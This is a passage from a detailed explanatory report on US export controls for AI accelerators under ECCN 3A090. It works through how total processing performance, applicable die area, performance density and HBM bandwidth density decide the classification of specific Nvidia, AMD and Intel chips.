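Doubling the figure to 31,664 would make the H200 appear to exceed the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China, when it is well below it. Leaving out the 2 is the more dangerous mistake, since it could make a controlled chip appear uncontrolled.

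Rounding matters when a chip is close to a limit. Introl gives AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800, based on a rate of 1,300 teraflops. AMD's own figure of 1,307.4 teraflops gives a TPP of 20,918. The chip still qualifies, but it is 82 below the limit of 21,000 instead of 200.

The lighter control in 3A991.p also causes confusion because, for its limit of 8 TOPS, exporters count operations in the same way but do not multiply by the bit length.

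### A two-die Blackwell and half of one

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have two large compute dies in one package, joined closely enough that software treats them as a single processor. The B300 belongs to the later "Ultra" generation. The table uses the dense rates Nvidia publishes for the B300 version in its GB300 systems, in trillions of operations a second. The last column is based on the assumption that each die does half the work.

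| Format | Rate of the package | TPP of the package | TPP of one die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 6-bit | 5,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 8-bit floating point | 5,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| TF32 | 1,250 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The B300's TPP is therefore 60,000. Nvidia sharply cut the chip's 8-bit integer and 64-bit rates to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic, so those formats score far lower. The B300 for air-cooled servers is about a tenth slower at 4 bits, so an exporter needs the datasheet for the exact product. The earlier B200, in the version for Nvidia's GB200 systems, performs 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and scores 40,000 at 4, 8 and 16 bits.

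The B300 also shows that halving a chip's sparse rate can underestimate its dense rate. Nvidia lists a sparse 4-bit rate of 20,000, only a third higher than the dense rate. Halving that would give a dense rate of 10,000 and a TPP of 40,000, well below the true figure.

TF32's bit length could be counted as 32 or 19, because the format occupies 32 bits in memory but the multiplier uses only 19 of them. Counting 19 would lower the package's TF32 TPP from 40,000 to 23,750. The bit length of Nvidia's 4-bit format is also open to question, because each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. Spreading that factor over the block would add half a bit to each number and raise the package's TPP in that format to 67,500. The natural reading is 4 bits, since the scaling factor is not an input to each individual multiplication. Neither question affects the B300's classification.

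In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was developing a single-die chip for China, provisionally named the B30A, with about half the computing power of the B300. Half of the B300's 60,000 is 30,000, more than six times the 4,800 threshold, so the B30A would fall under 3A090.a whatever its density. Nvidia would have had to disable 84% of the die to get down to 4,800, and then the density test would have applied. Dividing the B30A's performance among dies that each score below 1,600 would take at least 19 dies. Removing one die from a flagship accelerator makes a weaker product that the government might agree to license, but the rule still covers it.

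In November 2025, The Information reported that the White House had told federal agencies it would not allow the sale. The following month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but the permission did not cover Blackwell chips.

At 8 or 16 bits, the B30A would have scored 20,000, under the limit of 21,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026. Its memory bandwidth, half of the B300's, would also have been within the separate bandwidth limit. Only its 4-bit score would have exceeded the processing limit. Even a slower version would have had trouble with the other conditions. The cap on exports is half of the product's US shipments, so a chip made only for China, with no US shipments, could not qualify.

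### Vector and matrix units

An accelerator core usually contains two kinds of arithmetic unit. Matrix units multiply blocks of numbers at once and supply nearly all of the advertised AI performance. Vector units operate on rows of numbers and handle the remaining calculations. The two often share power, data paths and the hardware that issues instructions, so they may not be able to run at full speed at the same time.

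The formula covers "all processing units on the integrated circuit", which suggests adding both. However, MacTOPS must be a theoretically possible rate, so a combined rate that the circuit could never reach does not fit. The older APP measure for computers includes only processors that run simultaneously. The TPP notes have no such condition, and a lawyer could use its absence to argue either for or against adding both.

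The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has indirectly indicated that it does not add the performance of a chip's vector units to that of its matrix units. The preamble to its January 2026 rule names the MI325X as an example of a chip with a processing performance below 21,000. The matrix units alone account for 20,918. AMD rates the vector units at 163.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which would add 163.4 × 32, or 5,229, for a total of 26,147. BIS could not have used the chip as an example if it had added the two. BIS did not show its calculation, and an example in a preamble carries less weight than a definition, but exporters can reasonably follow it for chips built in the usual way. The case for leaving out the vector units would be much weaker if a designer put them on a separate die that could run at full speed alongside the matrix units.

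### Different processors in one package

AMD's MI300A combines six graphics compute dies with three dies of ordinary processor cores. All nine can do multiply-accumulates, so all nine count toward the total. The graphics dies perform 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,690. By a rough calculation, the 24 ordinary cores add about 90, less than 1% of the total.

The order of the steps matters more when two dies are about equally powerful and are fastest in different formats. Suppose a package has these scores:

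| | 16-bit TPP | 8-bit TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Die X | 1,400 | 700 |
| Die Y | 600 | 1,200 |
| Sum | 2,000 | 1,900 |

An exporter who adds the dies' scores in each format and then takes the highest total gets 2,000. An exporter who takes each die's best score and then adds them gets 2,600 (1,400 + 1,200). If the package has 1,000 square millimetres of counted area, it falls outside 3A090 under the first method but within 3A090.b under the second.

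The notes support both figures. The instruction to pick the highest value refers to the circuit as a whole, which favours 2,000. But the instruction to aggregate refers to the TPP of each processing unit and does not require every unit to use the same format, which allows 2,600. The higher figure is the safer answer. It also seems the better one if the two dies can work at the same time, because the package can then reach that rate.

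Programmable logic is also hard to rate, because the buyer decides what circuits to build from it. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that such a chip therefore has no inherent calculating ability, and BIS replied that its rewritten entry dealt with the problem. These chips usually contain some ready-made multipliers, for which the manufacturer publishes a peak rate, but a buyer can build more from the general-purpose logic. The highest published rate is a workable figure, but it may be below the theoretical maximum, depending on how much of the chip someone could turn into multipliers.

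### Units that are switched off

Manufacturers often build spare units into a die so they can still sell it if a few are defective. Each of the eight compute dies in the MI325X has 40 compute units, of which AMD enables 38. With all 40 working, the package would have a TPP of about 22,020 and exceed the January limit. BIS's use of the chip as an example therefore implies that permanently disabled units do not count towards TPP, though their area is a separate matter. Excluding them from TPP also fits the definition, since a unit that can never run adds nothing to the theoretical peak.

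CSET points out that a single unpackaged die may have a higher TPP than the finished chip, because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging.

Limits set in firmware or driver software are harder to defend, because someone may be able to remove them. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted a restriction it had placed on its RTX 3060 graphics card to make it less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. If an update can restore a unit, that unit still seems to count toward the chip's theoretical performance. The notes do not address this question. A cautious exporter would leave out only units that the manufacturer has physically and permanently disabled, for example by blowing fuses on the die.

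The Bureau of Industry and Security now has some ways to check chips that need case-by-case licences for export to China. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and a US laboratory must confirm that the TPP is no higher than they stated. The laboratory may choose a sample from each batch to test. Testing chips as shipped could still miss performance that a later update would unlock, unless the laboratory also examined how the manufacturer had limited the chips' performance.

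### Processing inside memory

Some memory chips can do arithmetic, which avoids sending data to the processor and back. Note 1 to 3A090 lists "in-memory processors" among the circuits the entry covers, so they have no general exemption. If a memory stack with this ability is in the same package as the compute dies, its processing units are on the same integrated circuit, and their performance counts toward the total.

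Memory stacks have had little processing performance so far. Samsung described a stack of high-bandwidth memory in 2021 that could perform 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 19.2. Eight such stacks would add about 154. That is very little compared with the TPP of a B300, but it would raise the TPP of a package with one compute die from 1,500 to 1,654, above the level at which performance density begins to matter.

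Other in-memory designs are analogue and multiply by passing electric currents through an array of memory cells. ECCN 3A090 covers circuits with at least one "digital processing unit", and it is debatable whether an analogue array is one. Note 1 doesn't distinguish between analogue and digital designs. If the array does count, its inputs may be voltages with no obvious bit length, so the exporter would have to use the bit length of the digital numbers the chip converts into those voltages.

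## Working out die area and performance density

An exporter of a data-centre chip needs to know its performance density only if the TPP is at least 1600 and below 4800. The formula is short:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die area is the difficult part to work out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined it in 2023 in Technical Note 4 to ECCN 3A090, which is separate from the Note 4 that deals with computers. The applicable die area is measured in square millimetres and includes "all die area of logic dies" that the foundry made on a process with non-planar transistors.

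That definition doesn't depend on whether a die does any multiply-accumulates. TPP comes from the processing units in the package, while the area comes from whole dies, some of which may have no processing units. Two packages with identical compute dies can therefore have very different performance densities.

### Which dies count

| Part of the package | Transistors | Counts towards the area? |
|---|---|---|
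| Compute die | Non-planar | Yes |
| Input/output die, 6 nm | Non-planar | Yes |
| Input/output die, 28 nm | Planar | No |
| Separate cache die, 7 nm | Non-planar | Probably |
| Passive interposer or bridge | None | No |
| Active interposer | Either kind | Only if non-planar |
| Memory dies in an HBM stack | Memory process | No |
| Blank silicon for support or cooling | None | No |

An input/output die handles the traffic between the compute dies, the memory and the rest of the system. Its circuits gain little from the newest manufacturing processes, so designers often put them on a separate die made with an older, cheaper process. If that process is non-planar, as 12-nanometre FinFET is, the die's whole area counts, and each square millimetre lowers the performance density as much as a square millimetre made with the most advanced process.

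A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor will need again soon. When it shares a die with other circuits, its area counts because the area of the whole die counts. A separate cache die, like the one AMD stacks on the compute die in some processors, is harder to classify. It consists almost entirely of memory cells, so someone could call it a memory die, but the foundry makes it on a logic process, and the technical notes do not define "logic die". An exporter who relies on a cache die to get below a density limit should repeat the calculation without it and, if the classification changes, ask BIS.

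Passive interposers and passive bridges contain only wiring, so they are not logic dies, although an interposer can be the largest piece of silicon in the package. An active interposer also has transistors, for example to route data between the dies above it. Intel used FinFETs in the two base dies of its Ponte Vecchio accelerator, so these dies count toward the die area. Their combined area is larger than that of all the compute dies on top of them.

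The name of a process does not always show which kind of transistor it uses. Intel's 22-nanometre process used FinFETs, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's 20-nanometre process was planar. Some foundries also offer planar processes on a special insulated wafer at 22 nanometres and below. An exporter that did not design the chip may have to ask the manufacturer about each die.

The formula counts the performance of planar compute dies, because TPP covers every processing unit on the circuit, but it excludes their area. Suppose a package has a non-planar die with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 500 square millimetres, and a planar die with a TPP of 300 and an area of 600 square millimetres. The exporter divides 1,800 by 500 and gets 3.6, which puts the package in 3A090.b. Dividing by all 1,100 square millimetres would give about 1.6, and the package would fall outside 3A090.b.

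The area also has to belong to the same integrated circuit as the TPP. This matters if an exporter follows CSET and adds up the figures for all the packages on a board. That reading brings more boards under control, but it could also help some exporters by lowering the density. Suppose an accelerator has a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres, for a density of 7.5. It shares a board with an ordinary processor that has a TPP of 50 and an area of 600 square millimetres. The board as a whole has a density of 3,050 ÷ 1,000, or 3.05, which is in the range of 3A090.b. If each package is counted separately, the accelerator is in 3A090.a and brings the board into 4A090.a. Counting each package separately is the better reading, so an exporter should not use a neighbouring chip to lower the density.

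### Stacked dies and disabled circuits

When one die sits on top of another, the exporter adds both areas, because the definition refers to the area of the dies, not to the space they take up in the package. A compute die of 100 square millimetres on a base die of 150 gives an applicable area of 250, although the stack covers only 150. Designers can therefore lower a chip's performance density by stacking dies, without making the package wider.

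A unit that the manufacturer has permanently switched off adds nothing to the TPP, as BIS's treatment of the MI325X implies. Its silicon still counts towards the die area, because the definition covers "all die area". Switching off half the cores on a die therefore halves both its TPP and its performance density.

Whether a die's area counts is less clear when the whole die does nothing, as when a packager mounts a compute die that failed its tests next to a working one purely to add area. The exporter could argue that the area counts because the foundry made the failed die as a logic die on a non-planar process, and the definition does not require it to work. BIS could answer that an unconnected die is not part of the integrated circuit and has the same function as blank silicon. BIS's position seems stronger, especially if the die's only purpose is to change the classification. The exporter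 has a much safer case if the die is connected but partly disabled.

### Packages without a non-planar die

If every logic die in a package is planar, the applicable area is zero and the formula divides by zero. The notes do not cover this case. The best reading is that such a package has no performance density, so it cannot meet any condition requiring a density of 3.2 "or more". It would be subject only to the threshold of 4800, which does not involve area. This reading also fits the purpose of the density test, which was to catch newer designs.

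This is likely to affect few products. Google's first tensor processor, a planar 28-nanometre chip from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 736. A package would need three of them to pass 1,600, for a total of 2,208.

But adding a FinFET controller die of 20 square millimetres to that package would raise the applicable area from zero to 20, and the density would be 2,208 ÷ 20, or about 110. The package would then be in 3A090.a, although its performance would be almost the same. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, but it follows from the formula, and an exporter with such a design would need an answer from the agency.

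### AMD's MI300X

AMD's MI300X shows how much the dies other than the compute dies can matter. It has eight compute dies made on a 5-nanometre process, stacked in pairs on four input/output dies made on a 6-nanometre process. Both processes use FinFETs. The input/output dies rest on a passive interposer, next to eight stacks of HBM. The chip has the same peak rate as the later MI325X and therefore the same TPP, 20,918.

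Published estimates put each compute die at about 115 square millimetres and each input/output die at about 370. The compute dies therefore total 920 square millimetres and the input/output dies 1,480, for a combined area of 2,400, excluding any logic in the memory stacks.

| Area used | Square millimetres | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies only | 920 | 22.7 |
| Space covered by the stacks | 1,480 | 14.1 |
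| All non-planar logic dies | 2,400 | 8.7 |

The last row follows the rule. Including the input/output dies cuts the density by more than 60%, but it doesn't change this product's classification. Its total processing performance is far above 4800, which puts it in 3A090.a at any density.

Counting the area of the input/output die would change the classification of a smaller product built from the same parts. One compute die has a TPP of about 2,615. On its own, it has a performance density of 22.7 and falls under 3A090.a. A package with that die mounted on one input/output die has an applicable die area of 485 square millimetres and a performance density of 5.4, so it falls under 3A090.b.

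AMD could also keep all twelve dies and reduce their performance, but it would have to cut the chip's performance by about 82% to reach a TPP of 3,800. At that TPP, the full package would have a performance density of 1.58 and be outside both paragraphs. If only the compute dies counted, the density would be 4.1 and the package would be in 3A090.b.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia introduced the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. It uses the same design of compute die as the H200, with an area of 814 square millimetres, but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both rates give the same TPP:

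148 × 16 = 2,368 and 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.91. That is below the limit of 3.2 at this TPP, so neither paragraph covered the chip. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government required one on other grounds. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 on the same area, so its density is 19.4.

The H20 is close to two limits. Its TPP is 32 points below 2400, where the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6. At a TPP of 2400, it would need a die area of about 1,500 square millimetres to stay under 1.6. At its actual TPP, it needs more than 740 square millimetres to stay under 3.2, and its die area exceeds that by 74.

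That margin depends on counting disabled silicon. The die has 144 clusters of cores, of which Nvidia enabled 132 in the H200 and 78 in the H20. Nvidia also slowed the matrix units in each of the H20's remaining clusters, which accounts for most of the lost performance. If the rule left out disabled circuits, the H20 would fall under 3A090.b if its 66 unused clusters each occupied more than about 1.1 square millimetres. They are almost certainly larger than that.

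Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, name the H20, L20 and L2 as the strongest processors that Nvidia could export under the 2025 version of the entry, which kept the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia designed all three mainly for export. Each fits a slightly different gap in the rule:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Why it was free |
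|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP below 2400, density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | TPP below 2400, density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | TPP below 1600 |

The L20 has an even smaller margin than the H20. At its TPP, it needs a die area of more than 597.5 square millimetres, and its die exceeds that by less than 2%. The rule does not specify how to measure die area, and with margins this narrow the method could matter, for example whether the figure includes the thin strip around the edge of the die where the saw cuts.

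Del Sozzo and colleagues divide by the area of "the die", which gives the correct answer for these chips because each has only one compute die. For a package with several dies, like the MI300X, the exporter has to add up the die areas first.

### How area changes the classification

Adding identical compute dies to a package leaves its density unchanged but can change its classification, because the density limits depend on the TPP. Suppose a die has a TPP of 1,200 and an area of 800 square millimetres, for a density of 1.5. A package with one, two or three of these dies falls outside 3A090. A fourth die brings the TPP to exactly 4,800, which puts the package in 3A090.a.

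Non-planar area that adds no performance lowers the density. The imaginary accelerator, with two compute dies, has a TPP of 3,000, an area of 500 square millimetres and a density of 6, just above the 3A090.a limit of 5.92. Adding an input/output die of only 10 square millimetres would reduce the density to 5.88 and put the package in 3A090.b. To avoid 3A090.b as well, the package would need a total area of more than 1,875 square millimetres, so the designer would have to add more than 1,375 square millimetres, nearly three times the area of the two compute dies.

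Dividing a chip's TPP by the density limit gives the die area it must exceed to fall below that limit. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a die area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 10, so 3A090.a covers it. At the same TPP, it would need more than 4,000 ÷ 5.92, or about 676 square millimetres, to fall outside 3A090.a, and more than 4,000 ÷ 1.6, or 2,500 square millimetres, to fall outside 3A090.b as well. The table gives the area that a data-centre chip must exceed at several levels of performance.

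| TPP | To leave 3A090.a (mm²) | To leave 3A090.b as well (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 338 | 625 |
| 2,399 | 405 | 750 |
| 2,400 | 405 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 676 | 2,500 |
| 4,799 | 811 | 3,000 |
| 4,800 | Not possible | Not possible |

The die area a chip needs to avoid both paragraphs doubles when its TPP reaches 2,400. Lithography limits an ordinary die to about 858 square millimetres, so a single-die chip can have enough area just below 2,400 but not at or above it. This probably explains why Nvidia set the H20's TPP where it did. An uncontrolled chip would need at least two dies at a TPP of 2,400 and at least four at 4,799.

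A chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more is controlled however large its die area. The limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau also do not depend on performance density.

### Designing chips to fit the limits

The area figures do not show how useful a compliant chip would be. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied this for large language models in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, presented at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture in June. They describe it as the first study of how these rules affect chip design and of their economic side effects.

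The researchers first identified which chip features the rules limit. They then searched through many possible designs within those limits and compared the best ones with a baseline device that was already restricted. The comparison covered the two stages in which a language model answers a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and in decoding, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

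The optimised designs were 4% faster than the baseline at prefill and 27% faster at decoding. During prefill, the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for every token in the prompt, so its speed depends mostly on how fast it can do arithmetic, which the rules limit through TPP. During decoding for a single user, the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token and does little arithmetic with them, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b limits.

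Designers can also use extra die area for something useful, such as a larger cache, which adds no TPP, lowers the performance density and can avoid some memory accesses. However, the two percentages compare whole designs, so they do not show how much of the gain came from extra area.

Ning and Wentzlaff also argue for rules based on a chip's architecture. Theoretical arithmetic speed is a loose guide to performance, because two chips with the same TPP can run the same model at quite different speeds. When they combined the existing measures with limits on architectural features, the range of performance among the chips in a group narrowed by a factor of up to 42.4, compared with using theoretical speed alone. They suggest similar limits could define a gaming chip whose design makes it poor at AI work, so BIS would rely less on whether the maker markets a chip for data centres.

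In the thesis *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning writes that current regulations "seem counterintuitive" given how architects normally design chips. Under the density test, a designer can get a better classification by using more silicon for the same performance, whereas commercial pressure normally favors smaller dies because they cost less.

### What the extra area costs

The silicon itself costs less than one might expect. By a common approximation, about 143 dies the size of the 400-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,000 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If the wafer costs $17,000, roughly what analysts have estimated for a 5-nanometre process, each die costs about $119. The table ignores losses from defects, and its last row assumes three dies of equal size.

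| Goal | Area needed (mm²) | Chips per wafer | Silicon cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 400 | 143 | $119 |
| Leave 3A090.a | Just over 676 | 79 | $215 |
| Leave 3A090.b as well | Just over 2,500 | 20 | $850 |

An extra $100 to take a chip out of 3A090.a is a small expense for an accelerator that sells for thousands of dollars. The designer could also keep the original compute die and add area made on an older FinFET process, which the rule counts in the same way. If a 12-nanometre wafer costs $4,000, adding three dies of a little over 700 square millimetres each would cost about $160 and take the chip out of both paragraphs. These figures give some support to the view that the density test encourages designers to add area.

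The wafer price leaves out several other costs. Placing 2,500 square millimetres of logic side by side requires a very large interposer and leaves little room for memory. Stacking the dies saves space but makes them harder to cool. Each additional die adds an assembly step that could ruin the whole package. A new input/output die can cost tens of millions of dollars to design, and the designer will recover that money only if BIS does not change the thresholds again too soon.

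Nvidia avoided most of these costs by slowing down dies it already produced. But each H20 used as much silicon as an H200 and had only 15% of its TPP. When advanced wafers are scarce, the main drawback of making an H20 is that Nvidia gives up a stronger chip it could have made from the same silicon, unless the die was too defective to sell as anything better.

H20 buyers also got less performance for their money. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. (The first ratio implies a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which matches the slower, air-cooled version.) Compared with the H200, the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP and 2.57 times as much per dollar. By this measure, which doesn't account for memory, the H20's large die did not make up for its low performance.

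A chip that moves from 3A090.a to 3A090.b is still restricted, since exporters using the NAC exception for China must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS describes 3A090.b chips as less powerful, but says "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use them to train large AI systems.

The table shows how much silicon a buyer now needs to match one H200 by combining smaller chips, which is another way to judge the density test. It uses the largest TPP below each threshold and the smallest die area that keeps the chip free of the controls. For chips with a TPP below 1600, which have no density limit, it assumes the H200's density.

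| TPP of each chip | Area of each (mm²) | Chips needed | Total silicon (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,599 | 82 | 10 | 820 |
| 2,399 | 750 | 7 | 5,250 |
| 4,799 | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |

The H200 has a die area of 814 square millimetres. Matching it with the largest uncontrolled chips takes about 15 times as much silicon, so the test makes that workaround expensive. But matching it with ten small, dense chips takes hardly any more compute silicon than the H200 uses, although in practice each chip would need some extra area for its own connections. The buyer would mainly pay extra for ten packages, the memory in each, and the links between the packages.

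## Accounting for stacked memory

Most of the dies in an AI accelerator are memory dies, but almost none of them affect its classification. The DRAM layers in a stack of HBM do no multiply-accumulates, so they add nothing to the TPP, and they are not logic dies, so they add nothing to the applicable die area. It is less clear how to treat the base die at the bottom of each stack. A separate control applies to the memory when an exporter ships it without a processor.

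### The base die

Through HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200, memory makers generally built the base die with planar transistors on their own memory processes. A planar die adds no applicable area, whatever its function.

HBM4, the next generation, changes this for some suppliers. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a 4-nanometre FinFET process, and the foundry TSMC makes SK Hynix's on a 12-nanometre one. Both processes are non-planar, so whether a base die's area counts depends only on whether the die is a "logic die", a term the notes to 3A090 don't define.

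The wording favours counting the logic die beneath the stacked memory. Micron, the third large HBM maker, says it stacks DRAM on "logic dies" that interface with the system. BIS's technical note on memory, added in December 2024, similarly refers to HBM attached to a "logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface". An ordinary input/output die does much the same job, and its area counts if the foundry made it on a non-planar process.

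The argument against counting the base die rests mostly on the rule's purpose. BIS defined the applicable area in 2023, before FinFET base dies were on the market, and it wanted performance density to separate newer processors from older ones. A new base die is weak evidence of the age of the processor next to it. The 2024 note also belongs to a different paragraph, which treats the base die and the layers above it as one memory product. The rule's text still seems a stronger guide than its purpose, but an exporter who relies on the text without asking BIS takes a risk.

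The effect on density can be large. The table compares three packages with HBM4 from a supplier that uses FinFETs. Each base die is assumed to measure 120 square millimetres, roughly the footprint of a recent stack.

| Package | TPP | Compute area (mm²) | Stacks | Density without base dies | Density with base dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large two-die accelerator | 40,000 | 1,600 | 8 | 25.0 (3A090.a) | 15.6 (3A090.a) |
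| The imaginary accelerator | 3,000 | 500 | 4 | 6.0 (3A090.a) | 3.1 (3A090.b) |
| Small accelerator | 2,368 | 400 | 4 | 5.92 (3A090.a) | 2.7 (free) |

Counting the base dies cuts the large accelerator's density by more than a third, but its TPP keeps it in 3A090.a. The small accelerator has the same TPP as Nvidia's H20 with half the compute silicon. Counting the base dies moves it from the stricter paragraph to no control. The designer would not have to add any silicon, because the base dies are already part of the memory.

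The result could also depend on the memory supplier. Micron has kept its HBM4 base die on an in-house process, probably a planar one. If so, a small accelerator would have a density of 5.92 with Micron's memory and 2.7 with Samsung's. Until BIS answers the question, it is safer to leave the base dies out of the calculation, since that gives the higher density.

### The control on memory alone

BIS added paragraph .c to 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese companies were designing their own AI chips but relied on imported HBM, and the agency wanted to slow their production. The paragraph covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per square millimetre:

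Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

This is not the "memory density" that BIS uses elsewhere for DRAM, which measures storage capacity per unit of area.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* reports that the Chinese version of Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator has eight stacks of HBM2E with a total bandwidth of 3.7 terabytes per second, or about 462 GB/s per stack. If a stack covers 110 square millimetres, its memory bandwidth density is 462 ÷ 110, or 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre, more than twice the threshold.

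The next table repeats the calculation for other generations. The areas are approximate, and the last row assumes that an HBM4 stack is no larger than an HBM3E stack.

| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Memory bandwidth density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E, as in Gaudi 3 | 462 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3E, as in the H200 | 800 | 120 | 6.7 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 120 | 17.1 |

When BIS issued the rule, every HBM stack in production was over the threshold. Other kinds of memory are well under it. A GDDR7 chip, the type on recent gaming cards, transfers about 128 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of about 0.8 GB/s per square millimetre. The paragraph covers any DRAM circuit that exceeds the threshold, even if it departs from the industry standard for HBM.

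BIS chose bandwidth per square millimetre because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to avoid. If the limit were 400 GB/s per stack, a supplier could replace each HBM2E stack with two stacks of half the size and half the speed. Both would pass, and the buyer would get the same total bandwidth at little extra cost. Under the density test, each smaller stack would still score 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre, the same as the original.

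A larger area lowers this density too. When a stack comes in its own package, the exporter divides by the package's area, so the HBM2E stack would fall just below 2 in a package of 232 square millimetres. Each generation needs a larger package to do this, with the H200's stack needing 400 square millimetres and an HBM4 stack 1,024. A bulky package would also be awkward to use, because the fine wiring between a processor and its memory works only over short distances.

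### Before and after packaging

Once the memory is packaged with a processor, the exporter no longer tests it separately. The technical note excludes from 3A090.c any package that combines memory with a logic circuit and whose "dominant function" is processing. The exporter instead checks whether the package falls under 3A090.a or .b. A stack attached only to its own base die remains under 3A090.c, because the note expressly includes HBM on a control-interface die.

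| What the exporter ships | What decides the classification |
|---|---|
| A stack of HBM on its base die | Memory bandwidth density |
| A processor packaged with HBM | TPP and performance density of the package |
| A server containing that package | Whether any one package meets a 3A090.a or .b limit |

Licence requirements also differ between separate HBM and HBM inside a processor. Under the 2024 rule, HBM shipped separately needs a licence for Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered in either, wherever the memory is going. A processor in 3A090.a or .b also needs one for the D:1 and D:4 groups, except the friendly countries BIS excluded. A 3A090.b accelerator containing HBM can go to China under the NAC exception, but the same stacks can't use NAC if shipped separately. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for separate HBM that involve Chinese-headquartered companies and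 approve those for other companies' operations in China.

A package could have one compute die, a TPP of 1,500 and eight H200-type memory stacks. The stacks would need a licence if they were shipped to a Chinese company by themselves, and BIS would probably refuse it. In the package, they fall outside 3A090.c, and the package falls outside 3A090.a and .b because its TPP is under 1,600. A buyer who wanted only the memory could import the package and try to remove the stacks. This is difficult with normal joints, but a cooperative packager could make them weaker.

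BIS can address this through the words "dominant function", though the note does not explain how to judge dominance. In the example, the memory dominates by area, covering 960 square millimetres to the compute die's 250, but an honest customer would buy the product to use as a processor. Use is the more natural test of "function". Under that test, adding a token logic die that nobody intended to run would not take the memory out of 3A090.c.

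Licence Exception HBM also includes a check for missing memory. It lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries send older stacks to packagers in China. The stacks must have a memory bandwidth density below 3.3, and only HBM2 qualifies among those in the table. The designer of the final chip must have bought the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging site. If that site belongs to neither a US nor an allied company, the finished packages must go back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1%, such as 9,880 stacks returned out of 10,000 sent, is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping anything further to those parties, or report to BIS within 60 days.

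### What TPP leaves out

BIS wrote in the 2024 preamble that without fast enough memory "the full capabilities of the processor cannot be realized". But it applied that reasoning only to memory sold separately. Neither TPP nor performance density contains a term for bandwidth.

Ning and Wentzlaff's designs showed that memory bandwidth matters most while a language model is producing its answer. Consider a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, serving one user. The chip has to read about 70 gigabytes from memory for every token, so bandwidth limits its speed. Nvidia rates the H20 at 4,000 GB/s, which allows at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57 tokens a second. The H100, with 3,350 GB/s, could produce at most about 48.

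The arithmetic is light by comparison. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so 57 tokens a second require 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3% of the H20's 8-bit rate. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, and on this task it is the faster chip. (Serving many users together changes the balance, because the chip can use each weight for several of them once it has read it.)

Nvidia's engineers had cut processing performance, which BIS measured, but not memory, which it didn't measure. *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* also describes the H20 as weaker than the H100 in processing but stronger in memory capacity and bandwidth. Intel did something similar with Gaudi 3. The Chinese versions had a power limit of 450 watts, down from 900 for the module and 600 for the card, but kept all eight memory stacks.

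### The April 2025 requirement

The US government closed this route for the H20 without changing 3A090. In a securities filing, Nvidia disclosed that on April 9, 2025 officials had told the company it needed a licence to export the chip to China or other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The officials said they were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

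The EAR allow BIS to impose a requirement like this by notifying a company directly, so the limits did not have to appear in the control list. The public figures come from a Financial Times report about what Intel told its Chinese customers, which investingLive and TrendForce (2025) both summarised. A chip needed a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
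- input/output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
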